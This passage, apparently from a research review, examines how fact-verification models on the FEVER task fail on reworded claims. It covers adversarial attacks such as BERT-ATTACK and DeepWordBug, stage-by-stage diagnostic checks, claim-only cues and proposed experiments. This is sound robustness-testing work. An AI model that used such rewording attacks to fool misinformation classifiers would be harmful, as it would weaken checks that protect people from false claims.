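|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | words | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| DeepWordBug | letters | 31% | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| SCPN | the whole text | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

SCPN is the paraphrase generator by Iyyer and colleagues. Like the WordNet paraphrases, it changed many answers but ranked last when the score included text quality.

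The character score, which penalises reordering, equals 1 − d/L, where d is the number of characters, including spaces, to add, remove or replace, and L is the length of the longer text. For the claim alone, the "There is a movie" version of the Bullitt claim takes 22 edits in 60 characters, which gives 0.63. Adding "not" before "directed" in the original reverses the claim but takes only 4 edits in 51 characters, which gives 0.92, so only BLEURT can keep that rewrite from getting a high overall score.

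Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring rewrites that BERT-ATTACK produced against the smallest classifier on the FEVER task. Only 2 had the same meaning as the original. Another 8 differed in spelling or punctuation, 3 in grammar and 2 slightly in meaning, and 5 had changed so much that the old label might no longer apply. They counted all but those 5 as successes. FEVER's rules would exclude most of the 8 with typing errors and perhaps the 3 with altered grammar, so even the best similarity scores do not identify rewrites that a FEVER tester could use.

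BODEGA also has a stricter setting, which counts only refuted claims that the classifier originally got right. In this setting, the highest score any attack reached against BERT on the FEVER task fell from 0.53 to 0.41, and it fell for the other three classifiers as well. Testers who use such scores should choose this setting, or its equivalent for supported claims, because the classifier has only two labels, so changing a wrong answer corrects it.

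Human checks of a later contest suggest that an automatic score can miss many faulty rewrites. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, in which participants received several misinformation classifiers and tried to mislead them with small changes to the text. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains majority judgments on 680 of these altered texts. Annotators judged that fewer than half (318) preserved the meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. Agreement between annotators was moderate (kappa 0.52). The texts come from several tasks, so the share that preserved the meaning could be higher or lower for one-sentence claims.

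## Finding which stage of the verifier failed

A verifier that changes its verdict on a reworded claim may have missed the evidence, or it may have found the evidence and misjudged it. An error rate does not distinguish these faults, and they need different repairs. A tester can locate the fault with five checks, each run on the original claims and on their rewrites:

1. Give the entailment model gold evidence. Any accuracy it still loses is its own doing.
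2. Compare evidence recall. A fall means that rewording hurt retrieval.
3. Compare the loss in label accuracy with the loss in FEVER score. If the FEVER score falls further, the verifier is giving more right labels without the evidence for them.
4. Count which wrong labels the verifier gives.
5. Run a model on the claim without any evidence. Whatever it gets right beyond chance comes from the claim's wording or from memory.

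### Rerunning with gold evidence

Thorne and Vlachos gave the entailment models of the two baselines gold evidence. Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO have no gold evidence, so for these they used sentences from the Wikipedia page that best matched the claim by TF-IDF. The next table shows label accuracy under the label-preserving rules. The last column is the points lost divided by the accuracy before rewriting.

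| Entailment model | Evidence | Before | After | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | gold | 88.69% | 76.80% | 11.89 | 13% |
| Decomposable attention | its own retrieval | 52.42% | 43.89% | 8.53 | 16% |
| ESIM | gold | 88.27% | 72.11% | 16.16 | 18% |
| ESIM | its own retrieval | 52.50% | 43.52% | 8.98 | 17% |

Retrieval cannot explain the whole drop, because both entailment models lost 12 to 16 points even with gold evidence. They lost fewer points in the full pipeline only because they labeled fewer claims correctly there before the rewrites. The proportional losses are similar with and without gold evidence, which suggests that the entailment models also caused most of the loss in the full pipeline.

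Anyone repeating this test should choose the sentences for each NOT ENOUGH INFO claim once, using the original wording, and reuse them for the rewrite. If the program searches again with the new wording, the result will again depend partly on retrieval.

Thorne and Vlachos did not run this check on the four contest systems. For those, the evidence about which stage failed is indirect.

### Comparing evidence recall

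Thorne and colleagues measured recall and precision (the share of returned sentences that are gold evidence) in their 2019 comparison. These figures combine all 61 hand-written rules, so they include negated claims as well as reworded ones.

| System | Recall before | Recall after | Points lost | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 78.07% | 71.62% | 6.45 | 41.14% | 44.18% |
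| UCL | 80.78% | 75.98% | 4.80 | 65.23% | 59.76% |
| Athene | 86.04% | 80.93% | 5.11 | 24.36% | 22.30% |
| Papelo | 71.47% | 50.00% | 21.47 | 95.42% | 97.93% |
| Both baselines | 45.50% | 39.20% | 6.30 | 10.49% | 9.10% |

The paper's text gives Papelo's loss as 23.17 points, which does not match its table. The earlier test by Thorne and Vlachos shows the same pattern, with Papelo losing 20.23 points and the other systems losing 2 to 6.

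These losses in recall can explain a small part of the fall in FEVER score. Only supported and refuted claims need evidence, and they make up two thirds of a balanced test. UNC's 6.45-point loss in recall could therefore account for about 4 of the 19.92 points its FEVER score lost on the same test. The same arithmetic gives about 3 of Athene's 31.23 points and 3 of UCL's 22.12. These figures are rough, since a few rewrites may have gained evidence while others lost it, but they suggest that most of the drop came from the entailment stage. Retrieval probably mattered more for the baselines, where it could account for 4 of the 9 to 12 points lost.

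Papelo looks like the exception, since about 14 of the 17.51 points it lost went along with a drop in recall. But Papelo's entailment model also selects its evidence, so recall falls when the model misjudges a reworded claim. The rise in precision fits this account, because the few sentences the model still selected were almost all correct.

For a system built like Papelo, a tester should measure recall on both the pages the system retrieves and the sentences it returns. If the system still retrieves the right page but doesn't return the right sentence, the entailment model is at fault. Many recent verifiers also use a language model to choose passages, so it can be similarly unclear which stage failed.

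### Comparing label accuracy with the FEVER score

The gap between label accuracy and the FEVER score is the share of claims that a system labels correctly but with incomplete evidence. On the label-preserving rewrites, this share changed by less than 2 points for all six systems. UNC's, for example, fell from 3.22 to 2.98 points.

This check is easy to run, but it catches only one kind of failure. If the verifier also changes its label when it loses the evidence, both scores fall and the gap stays the same. Papelo would do this, since it answers NOT ENOUGH INFO when no sentence passes its filter. The gap is more informative when a rewrite changes the vocabulary, as in TMLab's claims with borrowed terms, where no correct label came with complete evidence.

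### Which wrong labels the verifier gives

On the altered claims, Athene mostly answered SUPPORTED and Papelo mostly answered NOT ENOUGH INFO. Athene still returned complete evidence for 81% of the claims that needed it, so in most cases the evidence was among the five sentences its entailment model read.

The two defaults affect the FEVER score differently. Suppose a test has 100 claims with each of the three labels, and a verifier gets 80 of each right. After the claims are rewritten, it returns a default label for a random half of them. Its label accuracy is 57% whether the default is SUPPORTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO, since it gets 90 claims right under the default label and 40 under each of the others. But the FEVER score requires evidence for the 90 correct SUPPORTED answers and not for the 90 correct NOT ENOUGH INFO answers.

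Defaulting to NOT ENOUGH INFO helped Papelo elsewhere, but that answer is always wrong on negated claims. Papelo's FEVER score fell by 14.78 points on the label-preserving rewrites and by 37.58 on the claims that the rules both negated and restructured. UNC's score fell by 20.48 and 29.89. Negation itself explains part of the larger losses, but Papelo's loss grew much more than UNC's did.

Neither paper gives a full count of answers by label. A tester should publish a three-by-three table of correct labels against returned labels for the original claims, and another for the rewrites. Even a split by correct label is useful. In the study by Wu and colleagues, rewriting changed InternVL3 8B's majority answer for 3% to 6% of claims shown with a supporting picture and for 11% to 15% of the same claims shown with a refuting one. The model already answered "support" 69% of the time for refuting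 pictures, so its answers there were closer to an even split and easier to change.

### Running the model without the evidence

On FEVER, a model that sees only the claim does much better than chance, which should not happen on a fair test. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to label claims with no evidence and got 61.7% right, where always choosing the most common label would get 33.3%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that another pretrained model, RoBERTa, got 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% with evidence. Without the NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, the figures are 79.09% and 92.24%, so the evidence adds only 13 points.

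Schuster and colleagues traced part of this to particular word pairs. They ranked each pair w for each label l by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(l | w) is the share of the pair's occurrences that fall in claims with label l, and p(l) is that label's share overall. Multiplying by p(w, l), which measures how common the combination is, keeps rare pairs from topping the list. The top pairs for REFUTED were mostly negations. In the training claims, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in REFUTED claims, as were 88% of those of "failed to" and 90% of those of "yet to". Annotators had produced false claims by negating true ones, even though the interface discouraged them from just adding "not".

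The rest of the claim-only accuracy might come from world knowledge, since a model that has learned that Berlin is Germany's capital can judge that claim without evidence. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained an older network, InferSent, on the claims alone. It scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from a large collection of text and 54.1% with random vectors, so world knowledge from the vectors added only about 3 points. World knowledge may contribute more to BERT's accuracy than to InferSent's, because BERT's training text included Wikipedia.

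They also built a test on which a claim-only model can only guess. A person takes a claim and its evidence, such as "Telemundo is an English-language television network" and a sentence calling the network Spanish-language, and writes the opposite claim and the opposite evidence. The two claims and two pieces of evidence make four pairs, and each claim is SUPPORTED by one piece of evidence and REFUTED by the other. The test has 956 pairs, and two people who checked 285 of them agreed with the labels 94% of the time. The next table compares accuracy on ordinary supported and refuted FEVER claims with accuracy on the new pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

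| Classifier | Ordinary FEVER | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UNC | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) confirms the result for BERT, which fell from 85.61% to 55.13%. Half of the evidence sentences are invented, so some of the fall could come from evidence that contradicts what a model learned in pretraining. But ESIM, which did not have BERT's pretraining, lost about as much, so cues in the claims are the more likely cause.

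Training can make a verifier rely less on give-away phrases in claims. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims whose label differs from the one their give-away phrase suggests. This raised BERT's accuracy to 61.6% on the new pairs and lowered it by 1.6 points on ordinary FEVER. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes two methods that use a claim-only model to discourage the main model from learning the same cues. These methods improved accuracy on the new pairs by 9.8 and 7.5 points.

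Pairs of this kind, such as the supporting and refuting pictures that Wu and colleagues used, also help show how rewording affects a model. If a rewrite raises the share of "support" answers with the supporting picture and lowers it with the refuting one, the model has become more accurate, and the reverse pattern means it has become less accurate. If the share moves the same way for both pictures, the model is responding to the claim regardless of the evidence. The cautious tone moved the share the same way for both pictures in all eleven models, as a cue in the claim would, though part of that shift was reasonable.

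### Lost overlap, unfamiliar patterns or cues in the claim

The five checks show which stage failed, but not why. An entailment model that fails on a reworded claim when given gold evidence may have relied on words shared with the evidence, on sentence patterns from its training data, or on cues in the claim itself.

**Lost word overlap** poorly explains why the hand-written rules mislead verifiers. Thorne and colleagues note that the rules mostly add very common words and reorder the rest. A few rules do remove a matching word, as when "directed" becomes "director". The "There is a movie" version of the Bullitt claim keeps all seven words that the original shares with its evidence and adds two that the evidence lacks, so the overlap falls from seven words in eight to seven in ten. A model that measured this proportion should therefore become less likely to answer SUPPORTED. Papelo's errors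 fit that prediction, but Athene's go the other way.

Overlap is a much better explanation when the rewrite replaces words. A synonym, an alias or a restated date removes the word that the claim shared with its evidence, so retrieval suffers first. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which a language model recast FEVER claims in a conversational style. One document retriever's recall fell from 90% to 72.2%, roughly three times the loss that the hand-written rules caused in most systems. *SUCEA* (2025) describes the same problem with claims written to fool fact-checkers, which share fewer words with their evidence. Its example turns criticism of the novel *Sister Carrie* "for never mentioning the name of God" into criticism "for taking the Lord's title in vain". This illustrates the loss of overlap, but it also changes the meaning, so it would not qualify as a rewrite here. Lost overlap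 only partly explains the failures on dates, because two systems with equal recall on the date rewrites differed widely in label accuracy.

**Unfamiliar sentence patterns** may better explain the errors caused by the hand-written rules, since Thorne and Vlachos designed the rules to produce such patterns. Thorne and colleagues likewise attribute Papelo's lost recall to claims that differ from its training data. The evidence is still circumstantial, because nobody seems to have compared these rewrites with equally large changes that produce familiar patterns.

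**Cues in the claim** can explain a drop only if the rewrite adds, removes or hides one. The label-preserving rules mostly leave phrases such as "failed to" in place, so the strongest cues that Schuster and colleagues found should survive. A model may also have learned that claims of the form "X is a Y" tend to have a certain label. Removing that pattern removes the cue but also makes the sentence unfamiliar. More than half of the training claims are SUPPORTED, so a model without its usual cues might predict that label by default, as Athene did.

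The negating rules give some indirect evidence about reliance on cues such as "not". Simply negating a claim cut the accuracy of decomposable attention with gold evidence from 89.03% to 56.97%, and that of ESIM from 88.65% to 57.93%. Negation reverses the label, so a model that relied only on shared words would keep its old answers and be right about 11% of the time. A model that answered REFUTED whenever a claim contained "not" would be right on perhaps half the claims, those whose new label is REFUTED. The results are closer to half, though a mixture of real understanding and word matching could also produce them. Splitting the results by new label would help, because a model that follows "not" fails only where the new label is SUPPORTED.

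### Faulty rewrites and unnatural sentences

Some of the drop may come from faulty rule-made claims rather than from the verifiers. In the worst case, these claims could account for about 17 points, more than the 12 and 16 points the two baseline models lost with gold evidence. The real effect was probably much smaller, but only a rerun on claims that people have accepted would show how much of those losses came from wording.

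The defender can also fairly say that any trained network does worse on sentences as unlike its training data as "There exists a movie". A drop on such sentences therefore shows only that the network learned from too narrow a set of claims, not that it matches words instead of meaning. This is still a fault in a verifier that people will use on claims written without FEVER's guidelines.

### An experiment that separates the causes

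The hand-written rules and the synonym attacks each change several things at once. A cleaner test crosses the two, with four versions of every claim. Wikipedia's sentence about *Bullitt* contains "film" but not "movie", which makes the example easy to build:

| | Word found in the evidence | Word not in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Common pattern** | "Bullitt is a film directed by Peter Yates" | "Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates" |
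| **Rare pattern** | "There is a film directed by Peter Yates called Bullitt" | "There is a movie directed by Peter Yates called Bullitt" |

All four claims are SUPPORTED, and replacing Yates's name with Phillip D'Antoni's makes all four REFUTED. After people have checked the claims, the tester runs the verifier on them with gold evidence. A drop in accuracy between the rows points to the sentence pattern, and a drop between the columns points to word overlap. The tester then runs a claim-only model on the same claims. If its accuracy also falls between the rows, the pattern was a cue. If its accuracy stays level while the verifier's falls, the verifier is having trouble comparing an unfamiliar sentence with the evidence.

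Retraining can test whether the verifier failed because the rewritten claims were unlike its training data. The tester adds claims made with half of the rules to the training set, then tests the model on claims made with the other half. The three labels should be equally common for each rule, so that the model can't infer the label from the rule. If accuracy recovers on the unseen rules, the model needed more varied training sentences. If it recovers only on the rules used in training, the model has memorised those patterns and other wordings will still mislead it.

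Aarnes and Setty ran a version of this with numbers in 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B on all six of their alterations, then trained it again with one left out. The next table shows accuracy on the alteration left out. The model always received gold evidence, so any failure occurred in the entailment stage. Claims with a restated number are true, and claims with a changed number are false.

| Alteration | Restated, trained on all six | Restated, this one left out | Changed, trained on all six | Changed, this one left out |
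|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" | 89.21% | 53.96% | 95.68% | 97.84% |
| Range | 93.16% | 65.79% | 95.79% | 95.26% |
| Digits to words | 91.20% | 93.06% | 96.30% | 62.04% |

The model rejected many true claims with "about" or a range when those forms were left out of its training data, and accepted many false claims when numbers changed from digits to words were left out. Training on the missing form fixed both faults, so the model could handle these forms once it had seen them. Learning to reject changed numbers in other forms made it reject true claims in forms it had not seen. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failures, because before any training the same model accepted 80.51% of the true claims with "about" and 85.29% of those with a range. A tester who adds rewrites to the training data should therefore also test kinds that were not added, in case the training has made the model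 worse on them.

*SUCEA* suggests a simpler experiment for retrieval. Its system searches once, asks a language model to reword parts of the claim using the results, and searches again. If recall on the rewritten claims recovers after the second search, lost overlap with the evidence was the cause. The language model may "correct" a false claim while rewording it, so the tester should use the edited text only for searching and judge the unedited claim.

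### Gold-evidence tests of newer models

The 2025 and 2026 tests by Mamta and Cocarascu, by Aarnes and Setty, and by Wu and colleagues supplied the evidence, so they ran only the gold-evidence check. When Aarnes and Setty restated the numbers in true claims, average accuracy over their three kinds of restatement went from 78.12% to 80.28% for GPT-5.4 Pro, from 74.71% to 73.56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 86.35% to 84.92% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. The untrained Qwen3-32B fell further, from 85.55% to 80.61%. Together with the few significant drops that Wu and colleagues found, these results suggest that a single ordinary rewording lowers the accuracy of most current entailment models by a few points at most. This is only loosely comparable with the 12-to-16-point drops of 2019, because the newer rewrites were not designed to produce rare sentence structures. Accuracy can also stay stable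 because a model is insensitive to details in the claim, as with the Qwen3-8B trained only on unaltered claims, which missed most of the changed numbers.

Language models also complicate the claim-only check, because a large model may label a FEVER claim correctly from memory rather than from cues in the wording. Deleting the evidence is inconclusive too. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) notes that a model may keep its right answer without the gold evidence because other sentences contain the same information or because annotators missed some valid evidence. Changing the evidence is more revealing than deleting it. If the sentence about *Bullitt* is edited to name a different director and the verifier still gives its old verdict, it is answering from memory or from the claim.

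None of these newer tests included a search, so they don't measure the stage where synonyms and aliases cause most of their errors. For a verifier built in 2026, recall is the measurement most likely to be missing, so a tester with little time should probably measure it first.
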